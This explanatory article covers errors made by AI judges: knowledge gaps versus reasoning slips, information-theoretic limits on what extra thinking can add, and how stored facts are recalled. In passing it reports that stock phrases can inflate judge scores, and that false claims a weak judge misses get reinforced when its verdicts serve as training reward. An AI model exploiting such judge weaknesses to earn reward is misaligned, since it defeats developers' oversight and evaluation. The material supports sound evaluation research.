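# Knowledge-bound and reasoning-bound errors of AI evaluators

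## What separates a grading error of knowledge from one of reasoning?

An AI judge is an AI model that grades or compares answers, usually those of other AI models. Developers started using AI judges because human graders are slow and expensive and disagree with each other, while older automatic metrics handle questions with many good answers poorly. BLEU, for example, costs almost nothing to run but only counts the words and phrases an answer shares with a reference text. A language model can follow written grading instructions and apply them to any number of answers. Developers use its verdicts to rank models on leaderboards, filter synthetic training data, and provide the reward signal in reinforcement learning, where training pushes a model towards whatever the judge scores highly.

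You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write the basic arrangement as

$$\hat{y} = J(x, C)$$

where $x$ is the material under evaluation, $C$ is the context that comes with it (instructions, a marking scheme, perhaps a reference answer) and $\hat{y}$ is the verdict. The formula looks trivial, but it lists everything that a judge without tools has to go on: the answer, the context, and whatever is already inside $J$.

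*From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) sorts judging formats by the number of answers the judge sees. In pointwise judging, the judge evaluates one answer, typically with a score or a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect", while in pairwise judging it picks the better of two. A typical pointwise prompt, like the one in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), asks for a step-by-step analysis followed by a rating from 1 to 10 on helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. Either format can include a reference answer. If the reference is trustworthy, the judge can mostly compare the two texts instead of working out for itself whether the answer is right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends references particularly for factual tasks, because the judge may lack reliable knowledge there.

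### Checking a judge against labels

Researchers test a judge on items for which they already have the correct verdict, called the ground-truth label. Some labels take little effort to produce. *JudgeBench* (2024) builds pairs of responses from existing datasets whose answers a program can verify, so its labels reflect correctness rather than style. Other labels take a lot of expert time. For *No Free Labels* (2025), Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues had financial professionals write 160 questions with reference answers, added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an older benchmark, and collected three expert annotations for each of 1,200 model responses.

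The usual measure is accuracy, which *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines as the fraction of examples where the judge's preference matches the label. Accuracy misleads when one label dominates. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve judges against human preferences on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. On some criteria the annotators nearly always chose a tie (94.6% of the time for safety). A dummy rule that always outputs the most common label reached 66.0% accuracy, and only one of the twelve judges beat it.

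For this reason many studies report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement between judge and label, and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each verdict appears in the judge's grades and in the labels. If 90% of answers are correct, a judge that passes every answer has an accuracy of 90% and a kappa of zero.

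Neither number shows why a verdict was wrong. A judge with 80% accuracy may get the other 20% wrong because it lacks facts, because it rushes, or for some other reason, and the remedies differ.

### What a judge has stored, and how long it thinks

One of the two quantities that matter for telling knowledge errors from reasoning errors is parametric knowledge, which is what training has stored in the model's weights, as opposed to what the model reads in the prompt or looks up. A judge that works closed-book, without search, documents or a reference answer, has only this knowledge to draw on.

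Parametric knowledge has gaps everywhere, but one of its limits can be dated: the training cutoff, after which events are absent from a model's training data. *Claude Fable 5.1*, a documentation page from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives both a cutoff for the training data and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. In the page's comparison of four models, the reliable cutoffs run from February 2025 for the small Claude Haiku 4.5 to June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1. If a developer used Haiku 4.5 to grade Fable 5.1, the judge's reliable knowledge would end sixteen months earlier than that of the model it grades.

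The other quantity is extra thinking, which is more text that a model generates before its verdict, without new outside information. One way to control it is a thinking budget, set as a number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Google lets users of Gemini 2.5 Pro set a budget from 128 to 32,768 tokens, though the model may overshoot or undershoot it. Another way, available to researchers who run open-weight models themselves, is budget forcing, in which software appends the word "Wait" each time the model is about to stop thinking, and the model continues. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) used this method on several of the models they tested in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*.

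Newer commercial models mostly replace the number with a named effort level. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists five, from low to max, and Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes the same five for Claude. Anthropic calls these levels soft guidance, because at every level the model determines for each request whether to think at all, and it may answer a simple factual question directly. An experimenter who raises a judge's effort level may therefore not get more thinking, especially on short factual items, and can only be sure by counting the thinking tokens afterwards.

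### Two wrong verdicts about a lease

A judge makes a knowledge-bound error when it reaches a wrong verdict because it lacks a fact. Supplying the fact corrects the error, but more thinking does not. In a reasoning-bound error, the judge had the facts it needed and still reached a wrong verdict, which more thinking corrects. Two invented cases show the difference. Their setting comes from a question in the benchmark of Krumdick and colleagues about IFRS 16, the international accounting standard for leases. Under the standard's simplified treatment, a company may charge the rent to expenses if the lease lasts twelve months or less or the asset is of low value.

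In the first case a company rents a crane for eighteen months. A model, asked how to book the rent, answers that IFRS 16 counts any lease of up to twenty-four months as short-term, so that the simplified treatment applies. Suppose that the judge never learned the real limit. The answer is clear and consistent, and the judge passes it. Given more time, the judge confirms that eighteen is less than twenty-four, checks the sums, and passes it again. If someone adds one sentence to the prompt with the twelve-month limit, the verdict flips. (A judge might perhaps guess the limit, since accountants draw many lines at one year. A guess could just as well go the other way.)

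In the second case, a company leases laptops for two years from 1 April for a total of 24,000. Because laptops are of low value, the simplified treatment applies and the expense is 12,000 a year. The judge is grading an answer that gives the expense for the year ending 31 December as 8,000. The answer counts April to December as eight months, but there are nine, so the correct expense is 9,000. The judge knows the lease rule and can count. When asked for an immediate verdict, it passes the answer because the method is sound and the figure looks plausible. When given room to work, it counts the months, gets 9,000 and fails the answer. Reminding it of the lease rule would not have corrected the immediate verdict.

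In the formula, the first error can be corrected only by changing $C$, while the second can be corrected without changing $x$ or $C$.

If the errors are defined by their cure, the kind of error depends on both the judge and the item. One judge might misgrade the crane answer because it lacks the rule, while another has the rule but reasons too little. An error can also need both cures, if the judge lacks a fact and would still have to reason carefully to apply it. A recall failure, where the fact is in the weights but the judge doesn't retrieve it, doesn't fit neatly under either definition.

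A judge's explanation is a poor guide to whether its error is one of knowledge or reasoning. Mikhailov and colleagues showed human readers the judges' written explanations without the question or the responses. When a judge's verdict was wrong, readers inferred the same wrong verdict from 87% of the explanations and the right one from only 2%. Wrong verdicts usually come with a coherent argument, so telling the two kinds of error apart takes an experiment that changes one condition at a time.

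### The simple account

The simple account is that extra thinking corrects reasoning-bound errors but not knowledge-bound ones. It combines the two definitions with an argument from Zhao and colleagues that thinking is a fixed model processing what it already contains, so it cannot add information about a fact the model does not have. In their tests on closed-book factual questions, more thinking did not consistently raise accuracy for most of the 14 models. Google's developer guidance similarly lists fact retrieval among the tasks that do not require thinking.

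The models in those tests were answering questions, whereas a judge sees a finished answer and must accept or reject it. Zhang and colleagues tested judges directly, running the same models from the small open-weight Qwen3 family with thinking switched on and off. The gains from thinking were largest and took the least extra computation in mathematics and coding, while on knowledge and safety items they were small and sometimes negative. The simple account predicts this pattern, but the support is weaker than it seems, because "knowledge" here describes the subject of a question and not the cause of an error. A judge can misgrade a history answer through a reasoning slip, or a mathematics answer because it never learned a theorem.

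More thinking can also turn correct verdicts into wrong ones. In *SLMJury* (2026), a small judge grading school mathematics was right 96.01% of the time on one test set when it had 10 tokens for its verdict, and 85.50% when it had 8,192. The new errors were concentrated in answers with partly correct working and a wrong result, where the judge followed the student's plausible steps to the student's conclusion. Neither definition covers errors like these, which are fixed by less thinking.

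Whether the simple account holds matters for the oversight of AI systems. Developers often want a cheaper, older or more trusted model to grade a more capable one, and the easiest way to help the judge is to give it a larger thinking budget, which requires no new model or human expert. If the account is right, that budget can replace capability only where the judge already has the facts. It would help with checking a derivation or tracing a bug, but not with the crane lease or with checking whether a claimed dosage matches current prescribing information, an example from You et al. The risk is greatest under knowledge asymmetry, when the model being judged has relevant facts that the judge lacks. Where verdicts serve as a training reward, a false rule that the judge cannot catch earns full reward each time the model states it, so training reinforces the rule.

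### Errors that are neither

Many disagreements between a judge and a label come from neither missing facts nor too little reasoning, and unless a study separates these out, it will misclassify them as knowledge or reasoning errors.

Bias is the best-documented type of error. Mikhailov and colleagues showed twelve judges each pair of responses in both orders. On average, the judges chose whichever response came first both times in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second both times in 4.2%. Judges differed widely, with the small Qwen2.5-7B choosing the first position both times in 45.7% of comparisons and Claude Sonnet 4 in 2.2%. The standard precaution, which Li and colleagues describe, is to run every comparison twice with the order swapped and record a tie if the verdicts conflict.

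Length is harder to deal with. Judges in the same study preferred the longer response in 64.9% of comparisons, and humans did in 60.2%. On overall quality, the gap grew to 9.1 points when one response was at least twice as long as the other, and it disappeared when the lengths were close. Longer responses also differ in content, so length itself may not explain the whole preference. Most of the judges also favoured responses from their own model family, by 5 to 11 points in nine of the twelve pairings of judge and related model. Some errors result from deliberate manipulation. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) cites attacks in which adding a simple stock phrase to any answer inflates its score.

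A judge may also apply a different grading standard from the people who made the labels. The experts in Krumdick and colleagues' study followed a strict rule, under which one wrong part made the whole response wrong. A judge that forgives a minor slip will disagree with them even if it knows every fact and follows every step. The problem is worse when graders award partial credit, as in the scoring of student solutions that *RealMath-Eval* (2026) examines. Judges and annotators may also differ on what counts as a tie. In 8.9% of the comparisons in *PRIMEAPE*, the five best judges agreed with each other but not with the human label, and in 57% of those cases they picked a winner where the annotator saw a tie. Stating the standard in the prompt may remove errors like these. But this adds to $C$, just as supplying the missing lease rule did, so an experimenter who supplies a missing fact and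 the marking rule together cannot tell which one removed the error.

Some questions have no single right verdict. Krumdick and colleagues designed their questions to be unambiguous and hired specialists to grade the responses, yet the annotators unanimously chose "correct" or "incorrect" for only 54% of them. The team discarded 14% as ambiguous because the three annotators reached no consensus or agreed that they were not sure. Had those items stayed in, the judge would have made errors on them that neither more knowledge nor more reasoning could correct.

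Finally, the label can be wrong. The 40 mathematics and reasoning questions that Krumdick and colleagues reused had reference answers written by GPT-4, and 15 of these were incorrect or reached the right result by invalid reasoning. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) warns that human annotations may not always be a reliable ground truth either. In *PRIMEAPE*, one annotator labeled each comparison and a reviewer checked the label, so nobody can calculate how often two annotators would have disagreed. If the judge is right and the label is wrong, the apparent error would fit the definition of a knowledge-bound error above, because it will persist however long the judge reasons and disappear once someone supplies the mistaken reference answer as a fact.

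## Why can't longer thinking supply a fact the judge never learned?

Zhao and colleagues' argument for the simple account uses a theorem from information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The theorem is correct and its proof is short, but it is hard to know which real questions satisfy its assumptions, and a judge's questions often don't.

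### Bits and birthdays

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If a question has $m$ equally likely answers, the entropy of the correct answer $A$ is $H(A) = \log_2 m$, so a coin flip has 1 bit of entropy and a fact with 1,000 equally likely values has about 10. The mutual information between $A$ and another quantity $B$ is the average drop in that uncertainty when someone learns $B$:

$$I(A;B) = H(A) - H(A \mid B)$$

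Here $H(A \mid B)$ is the uncertainty about $A$ that remains once $B$ is known. The mutual information is zero if $A$ and $B$ are independent, and it equals $H(A)$ if $B$ determines $A$. Learning which half of the 1,000 values contains the right one gives 1 bit of information.

The argument concerns facts that nobody could work out from other facts, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) calls arbitrary facts. In the paper's definition, each question has a list of candidate answers, and the correct one is picked at random, with equal probability for each candidate and independently of every other question. Birthdays nearly fit this definition. When the model DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to respond only if it knew, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Thinking harder about Kalai's career would not have narrowed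 down the day.

How often a model gets such facts wrong depends on how often they appear in its training data. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that a well-calibrated pretrained model must produce false facts of this type at a rate close to the share of facts that occur exactly once in that data. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data occur only once, such a model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no mistakes.

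### Thinking as the processing of a fixed model

Zhao and colleagues treat extra thinking as an algorithm that queries a trained model $\hat{p}$ any number of times. Each query may depend on everything the model has produced so far, and the algorithm then turns the whole transcript $T$ into a final answer $\hat{R}$. This covers both a single long chain of thought and a majority vote over many sampled answers. The algorithm may also read the probabilities that the model assigns to each candidate, but it can't consult anything outside the model.

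The result is a chain in which each item depends on the earlier ones only through its neighbour:

$$A \to \hat{p} \to T \to \hat{R}$$

Training is the only link between the fact and the model. (The model counts as a random quantity here, because its weights depend on what the training data happened to contain.) After training, each query depends only on the transcript so far, and each response only on the query and the weights. Neither step touches the world, so for given weights the transcript is statistically independent of the correct answer. The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem, then gives

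$$I(A;\hat{R} \mid c) \le I(A;T \mid c) \le I(A;\hat{p} \mid c)$$

where $c$ is the prompt. Thinking can lose information about the answer on the way from the weights to the page, but it can't add any.

To get from this ceiling to an error rate, Zhao and colleagues use Fano's inequality, which Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, describe as the oldest tool for proving limits that hold for every algorithm. The idea is that a response which is usually right leaves little uncertainty about $A$. If a lot of uncertainty must remain, the response must often be wrong. Write $I$ for the ceiling $I(A;\hat{p} \mid c)$, measured in bits. For $m$ equally likely answers,

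$$\text{error rate} \ge 1 - \frac{I + 1}{\log_2 m}$$

If a fact has 1,000 equally likely values and the model's weights hold 1 bit of information about it, the model will be wrong at least about 80% of the time, however long it thinks, because the lower bound on its error rate is $1 - 2/9.97$.

Fano's inequality gives only a lower bound on the error rate, and in practice the model would do worse. If its single bit identifies which half of the list contains the answer, the model still has to pick from 500 values and is wrong 99.8% of the time. If the 1 bit is an average, because the model has memorised a tenth of such facts and knows nothing about the rest, it is wrong about 90% of the time.

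*Probe Before You Preach* (2026) applies the same reasoning to diagnosing the misconception behind a pupil's algebra answer, a task close to grading. If two misconceptions lead to the same wrong answer, a chain of thought that a fixed model generates from that answer alone adds no information about which one the pupil holds. The pupil's working, or a response to a new question, could show which one it is.

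### From answers to verdicts

The bound above is useless for a judge that chooses between "correct" and "incorrect". With $m = 2$, the denominator is 1 and the right-hand side becomes $-I$, which is never positive, so the bound rules out no error rate. Zhao and colleagues do not cover verdicts, and the adaptation that follows is not theirs.

Suppose that half the answers in a test set are correct, so that the right verdict $V$ has 1 bit of entropy. Let $I$ now stand for the information about $V$ in everything the judge has to go on: its weights, the answer it is grading and the context. Call the judge's error rate $e$. With only two possible verdicts, anyone who knows the judge's verdict and whether it was mistaken also knows the right one. The uncertainty about $V$ that remains after the verdict therefore can't exceed the uncertainty about whether the judge erred, which is

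$$h(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

By the data-processing inequality, at least $1 - I$ bits of uncertainty remain, however long the judge thinks. So

$$h(e) \ge 1 - I$$

With no information, the judge can only guess, and its error rate is 50%. At $I = 0.2$ bits, $h(e)$ must be at least 0.8, so the error rate is at least about 24%. The minimum error rate falls to 11% at 0.5 bits and to just over 1% at 0.9 bits.

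A judge can do its job with much less knowledge than a model that has to produce the answer. In the earlier example of a fact with 1,000 possible values, a judge with the same single bit of knowledge knows which half of the list contains the right value, so it can fail every answer from the other half and pass the rest. If the wrong answers are random, it catches half of them and never fails a correct one. When half the answers it judges are wrong, its error rate is 25%, compared with 99.8% for a model answering the question with the same knowledge.

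But wrong answers are seldom random. If the answering model also knows which half is right, all its wrong answers fall in that half, so the judge passes everything and its error rate returns to 50%. Vague knowledge therefore helps a judge catch a wrong answer only when the answering model lacked that knowledge.

Kalai and colleagues prove a related link between answering and judging. They turn a pretrained model into a classifier that accepts a statement if the model gives it a high enough probability, then test it on an even mix of valid statements and random errors. The model's rate of generating errors is at least roughly twice the classifier's error rate. A model that can't tell true statements from false ones will therefore produce false ones, but poor results on factual questions do not prove that the same model would grade those questions badly.

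### Facts that a model can work out

Most facts are less arbitrary than birthdays. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the candidates are often not equally likely, in which case the smaller entropy of the actual distribution replaces $\log_2 m$ in the argument. If one candidate is far more probable than the rest, a model can guess it, as a judge might guess the twelve-month limit in the crane lease.

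Other facts follow from facts the model already has. One of the test questions asks who would have been Prime Minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. Limited to 256 thinking tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro worked out the new birth year, 1958, and then answered Harold Macmillan. With 512 tokens, it worked out that she would have turned ten in 1968, recalled who held office when, and correctly answered Harold Wilson. The weights held every fact it needed at both settings. Zhao and colleagues write such answers as $A = f(c, K)$, where $K$ is background knowledge and $f$ is the reasoning required. If $K$ is in the weights, more thinking can help compute $f$.

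Mathematics shows a deeper limit of the theorem. Mutual information ignores how much computation an observer needs, so someone who knows the axioms and the rules of inference already has, in this sense, full information about every result that follows from them. The ceiling $I(A;\hat{p} \mid c)$ is then as high as it can be and rules nothing out. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, and so does not easily explain how mathematicians learn anything by reasoning from axioms. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines an alternative measure that counts only the information an observer with limited computing power can use. Computation can create this usable information, in violation of the data-processing inequality.

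A language model is limited mainly by how much computation it can do in sequence. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) models one pass through a transformer, the standard architecture of language models, as a circuit of fixed depth. A longer input makes the circuit wider but not deeper, so work that requires many steps in a row has to be done in the written chain of thought. For example, Kalai and colleagues report that when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three across ten trials, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and counted one. Models read tokens rather than letters, so the count is hard to get without spelling the word out, but it required no fact that DeepSeek-V3 lacked.

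Zhao and colleagues distinguish two regimes. In the compute-limited regime, the model has enough information about the answer but hasn't fully extracted or used it, so more thinking can help. In the information-limited regime, the model has little information to extract. The theorem limits accuracy only in this second regime, and it gives no way to tell which regime a question belongs to, because nobody can measure $I(A;\hat{p} \mid c)$ from a real model's weights. A fact that is stored but hard to recall counts as information in the weights, so the theorem leaves open whether thinking could recover it. An error that persists through a long chain of thought could come from a missing fact, but it doesn't prove that the fact is missing.

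A judge can also draw on the answer it is grading, which may come from a better-informed model. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives a ceiling from the information in a model's input, and for a judge this input includes the answer. More thinking might then correct a verdict without any new facts about the subject. For instance, if a date in the answer conflicts with another two lines later, the judge has to compare the two lines to use that information.

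### Fourteen models thinking for longer

Zhao and colleagues tested models on answering questions, not on judging answers. They used 800 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions such as who received a particular award in 2010, and 600 from FACTS Parametric, which reflects what people commonly want to know. They also used all 824 questions from FRAMES, many of which require combining several facts, like the one about Princess Diana. They told most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". GPT-4o mini then graded each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. This grader was also an AI judge, but it had the reference answers, and human annotators disagreed with it in only 2 of 300 sampled cases.

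Longer thinking hardly changed accuracy for most of the 14 models, though switching thinking on at all did help most models that offer the choice. OpenAI's o4-mini produced more than eight times as many thinking tokens at high effort as at low, with almost the same accuracy on all three sets. GPT-5 and the open-weight gpt-oss-20b gained 3 to 5 points on FRAMES between low and medium effort, and nothing more at high. The two Gemini 2.5 models were the main exception, gaining over 6 points on SimpleQA as their thinking budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens. They had often run out of tokens mid-thought at the lower setting, and doubling the budget to 2,048 didn't improve accuracy further. With majority voting over 15 samples per question instead of a single sample, o3-mini used over 15 times as many tokens and was no more accurate.

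The share of questions that the models answered wrongly, which Zhao and colleagues call the hallucination ratio, changed much more. From low to high effort on SimpleQA, it rose by 25 points for gpt-oss-20b, over 15 for GPT-5 mini and 9 for GPT-5, but fell by 4.4 points for Grok-3 mini.

Most of these changes came from shifts in how often the models declined to answer. When gpt-oss-20b gave a new wrong answer on SimpleQA at high effort, it had declined the same question at low effort 95.0% of the time. Grok-3 mini shifted the other way. When high effort removed one of its wrong answers, the model declined to answer 93.1% of the time instead of finding the right answer. The theory explains why accuracy stays flat, but not why more thinking makes one model answer more often and another less often.

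It's unclear how much of this applies to judges. A judge that must return a verdict can't decline, so the main cause of the extra wrong answers doesn't directly apply unless the judge may also return "unsure". The flat accuracy is more likely to carry over, at least for facts the graded answer gives no clues about. But all 14 models came out in 2025, and newer models may store more facts for thinking to work on.

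Longer thinking can still improve results in a subject that requires a lot of knowledge. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, tested gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. Both did better overall at high reasoning effort than at medium, perhaps because many medical questions also require the model to apply its knowledge to a case.

Zhao and colleagues compared the two regimes directly by running GPT-5-mini on 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of obscure questions with several interlocking clues. In one, the model must find the title of a 1980s animated film through a 2023 article whose author shares a name with the winner of an architecture medal.

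| GPT-5-mini on BrowseComp-Plus | Accuracy with more thinking | Wrong answers with more thinking |
|---|---|---|
| With a search tool | 41.2% to 53.0% | 16.6% to 8.0% |
| Without search | unchanged | up by over 10 points |

The run without search used nearly 20 times as many thinking tokens at the highest setting as at the lowest. With search, the judge is limited by the combined information in the model and the documents, and extra computation can use what the documents add.

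However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of thinking. A model with a search tool can use a larger budget to run more searches, so it may gain both more evidence and more time to consider it. A cleaner test would give the model the same documents at every setting. Models also don't always use extra thinking to gather evidence. *Before Reasoning Can Fail* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with tools for finding and reading documents. A thinking budget of 1,024 tokens made the model more likely to answer without reading any documents on all three datasets, and it was also right less often.

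### Thinking that entrenches a false belief

If thinking can't add information about a missing fact, the best a model can do is stay as unsure as it was. Some models become more confident instead. Zhao and colleagues give the example of gpt-oss-20b being asked when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a Fellow of the AAAI, an AI society. At low effort, the model considered 2011, 2012 and 2014, then said it didn't know. At high effort, it suggested 2005 as a possibility, imagined a CV with that date on it, "recalled" seeing the name on the society's 2005 list, and answered 2005. The correct year is 1993.

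This resembles confirmation bias, the human tendency to look for support for what one already believes. As further evidence, Zhao and colleagues measured where the eventual wrong answer first appeared in the model's thinking. On SimpleQA, it appeared 45.7% of the way through at low effort and 17.2% of the way through at high effort, and at high effort it recurred more often afterwards. The recurrence is the better evidence because the positions are fractions of the total length. High effort made this model's thinking over eight times as long, so the wrong answer probably appeared later in absolute terms.

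Longer thinking does not always make a model hallucinate more. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests how models respond to questions about things that do not exist, found more hallucination in reasoning models than in others. But gpt-oss-20b's hallucination rate fell when its reasoning effort went from low to medium. That comparison is harder to interpret because the model often ran past the token limit at the higher settings.

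He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, measured entrenchment across many questions, including a judging task. Their measure uses a property of rational belief. Someone who expects to be more confident tomorrow should be more confident already, so nobody should be able to predict the direction of a change in belief from the starting belief alone. They had GPT-4o read each model's reasoning and rate, from 0 to 1, how strongly it favoured a conclusion at each stage, and then fitted

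$$\Delta b = \beta_1 b_{\text{prior}} + \beta_0 + \epsilon$$

where $b_{\text{prior}}$ is the earlier belief and $\Delta b$ the change. The slope $\beta_1$ should be zero. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, so the model drifts towards what it already favoured.

The slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and task that used chain-of-thought reasoning. In the judging task, models acted as a conference official deciding whether to accept a paper after reading its abstract, its reviews and the replies to them. The average slope there was 0.086 per reasoning step, so a model that started at 0.8 and one that started at 0.2 would move about 0.05 further apart with each step. Instructions to think critically barely lowered the average slope across all tasks, from 0.075 to 0.072.

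A positive slope can also arise when a model starts out too cautious, with beliefs too close to 0.5, and appropriately becomes more confident as it works through the evidence. This explanation does not fit the forecasting results well, because the setups with stronger entrenchment made less accurate predictions on questions whose outcomes were later known. He and colleagues could not show a link between entrenchment and lower accuracy for paper review, and they suspect that the acceptance decisions they used as labels are too noisy to reveal one.

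## When does thinking recover a fact the judge has stored?

Models often fail to produce facts stored in their weights, a case that the information-theoretic limit leaves open. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found that the strongest models they tested had stored nearly every fact in a large set drawn from Wikipedia. Without thinking, the same models failed to reliably recall a quarter to a third of them.

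### Absent, unrecalled or misused

The judge that passes the eighteen-month crane lease may never have learned the twelve-month limit. It may instead have the limit stored in its weights but fail to retrieve it while grading, even though it could complete the sentence if shown the surrounding paragraph of the standard. Or it may recall the limit and misapply it, for example by comparing it with the months left on the lease instead of the full term.

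Only absent and misused facts fit the two definitions used so far. An absent fact causes a knowledge-bound error, and a misused fact causes a reasoning-bound error if more thinking corrects it. A fact that the judge has stored but doesn't recall can cause an error that looks like either type, because supplying the fact corrects the verdict and sometimes more thinking does too. So an error that disappears with more thinking may have been a failure of recall rather than of reasoning.

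A fact can also be missing from the prompt, or present but misused. *ColaBench* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants that look up information for a user, includes a faulty health answer of each kind. One answer about scalp cooling left out a reason to avoid the treatment, which was also missing from the documents the assistant had retrieved. Another recommended foot baths to a user with nerve damage, although the assistant had read guidance on the risks of heat. Retrieving better documents might have corrected the first answer but not the second.

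### Testing storage and recall separately

A wrong answer looks the same whether the model hasn't stored the fact or can't recall it, so Calderon and colleagues test each fact in two ways. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts with ten questions each. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, leaving out any that were easy to guess or likely to change over time. It also wrote the questions and used Google Search to discard those with more than one possible answer. The team then checked the most suspicious items by hand and removed 43.

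The storage test recreates the context in which the fact probably appeared in the model's training data. For a fact about the Scottish band Love and Money, the model is given the Wikipedia passage up to just before the bassist's name and has to continue it. A second version follows the same passage with a question asking for the name. Thinking is switched off so that the model cannot work out the answer from other facts.

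In the recall test, the model no longer sees the passage. It gets two differently worded questions about who the bassist was (Bobby Paterson) and two reverse questions about which band Paterson formed with three former members of another group. It answers all four with thinking off and again with thinking on.

Each model answers each question eight times, and a grader with the reference answer marks the responses. The grade of a question $q$ is

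$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}$$

where $c_q$ and $i_q$ are the numbers of correct and incorrect responses. A model has stored a fact if $g(q) > 0.5$ for at least one of the two storage questions. It knows the fact if $g(q) > 0.5$ for all four recall questions.

Combining the tests gives five profiles. The model may recall a stored fact directly, recall it only with thinking, or fail to recall it even with thinking. If a fact fails the storage test, the model may still answer correctly with thinking, by inference or a good guess, or it may not answer correctly. The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for six of the 13 models.

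| Model | Stored, recalled directly | Stored, recalled only with thinking | Stored, not recalled | Not stored, answered with thinking | Not stored, not answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 1.0 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 0.3 | 4.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 0.5 | 23.1 |
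| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 85.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 98% and 95% of the facts. Most of the smallest Gemma model's failures were on facts it had not stored, but Gemini 3 Pro had stored nearly nine in ten of the facts it could not produce even with thinking. If a strong judge keeps misgrading an answer about a fact of this kind however long it thinks, it has most likely stored the fact but can't recall it.

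In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not directly recalled, and only about 5–20% of the facts that were not stored. The second range is uncertain for the best models because they had so few unstored facts (only about 40 for Gemini 3 Pro). Still, the recovery rate was higher for stored facts across models, as one would expect if thinking mostly retrieves facts instead of deriving them.

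Thinking helped more with rare facts than with popular ones. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least viewed fifth of the pages with facts from the most viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. But of the facts it had stored, it directly recalled only 63.3% of the rare ones, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. Thinking added 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones.

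The storage test is more lenient than the recall test, which exaggerates the gap between storage and recall. A fact counts as stored after one success out of two, but as known only after four out of four. A model that names the bassist every time but gets one wording of the reverse question wrong is therefore counted as failing to recall the fact. The storage test's passage of about a hundred words may also contain clues that make the answer easier to guess. The profiles also leave out facts that a model knew without thinking but lost when thinking was on, so they show the most that thinking could add.

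A bigger problem for anyone choosing a judge is that the 95–98% figure does not carry over to private or recent facts. WikiProfile draws on Wikipedia, which is probably in every model's training data, perhaps many times over, and it excludes facts that change. A judge that grades answers about a company's internal accounts or last month's prescribing guidance will need many more facts that it hasn't stored, including everything after its training cutoff.

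### Why thinking helps with a one-step question

Saying who played bass in a band takes no multi-step logic, so it is odd that thinking helps. Calderon and colleagues tested whether thinking only makes answers more varied, so that a few of the eight answers to each question happen to be right. In models trained to think, thinking increased the number of questions they got right on nearly every attempt, which extra variety could not do. In most of the Gemma 3 models, which were only prompted to reason, more questions got at least one correct answer but fewer got consistently correct ones. A judge usually gives one verdict, so prompting a model without such training to reason may do little for its recall.

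Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, looked for the mechanism. They tested three models whose thinking can be switched on and off, using 1,000 questions from each of two sets. The sets were SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up part of SimpleQA, and EntityQuestions, which uses templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?". Their main measure was pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, for $k$ up to 100. Thinking raised pass@k for all three models on both sets. The gains were no larger on questions labelled complex than on simple ones, although fewer than a hundred questions were complex.

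The first mechanism is extra computation. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original text, and had the model answer from there. With one attempt per question, accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. With its real thinking, the model scored about 28% and 57% on nearly the same questions, so the repeated sentence produced most of the gain. The gap between the repeated sentence and real thinking was clearer when the model had many attempts.

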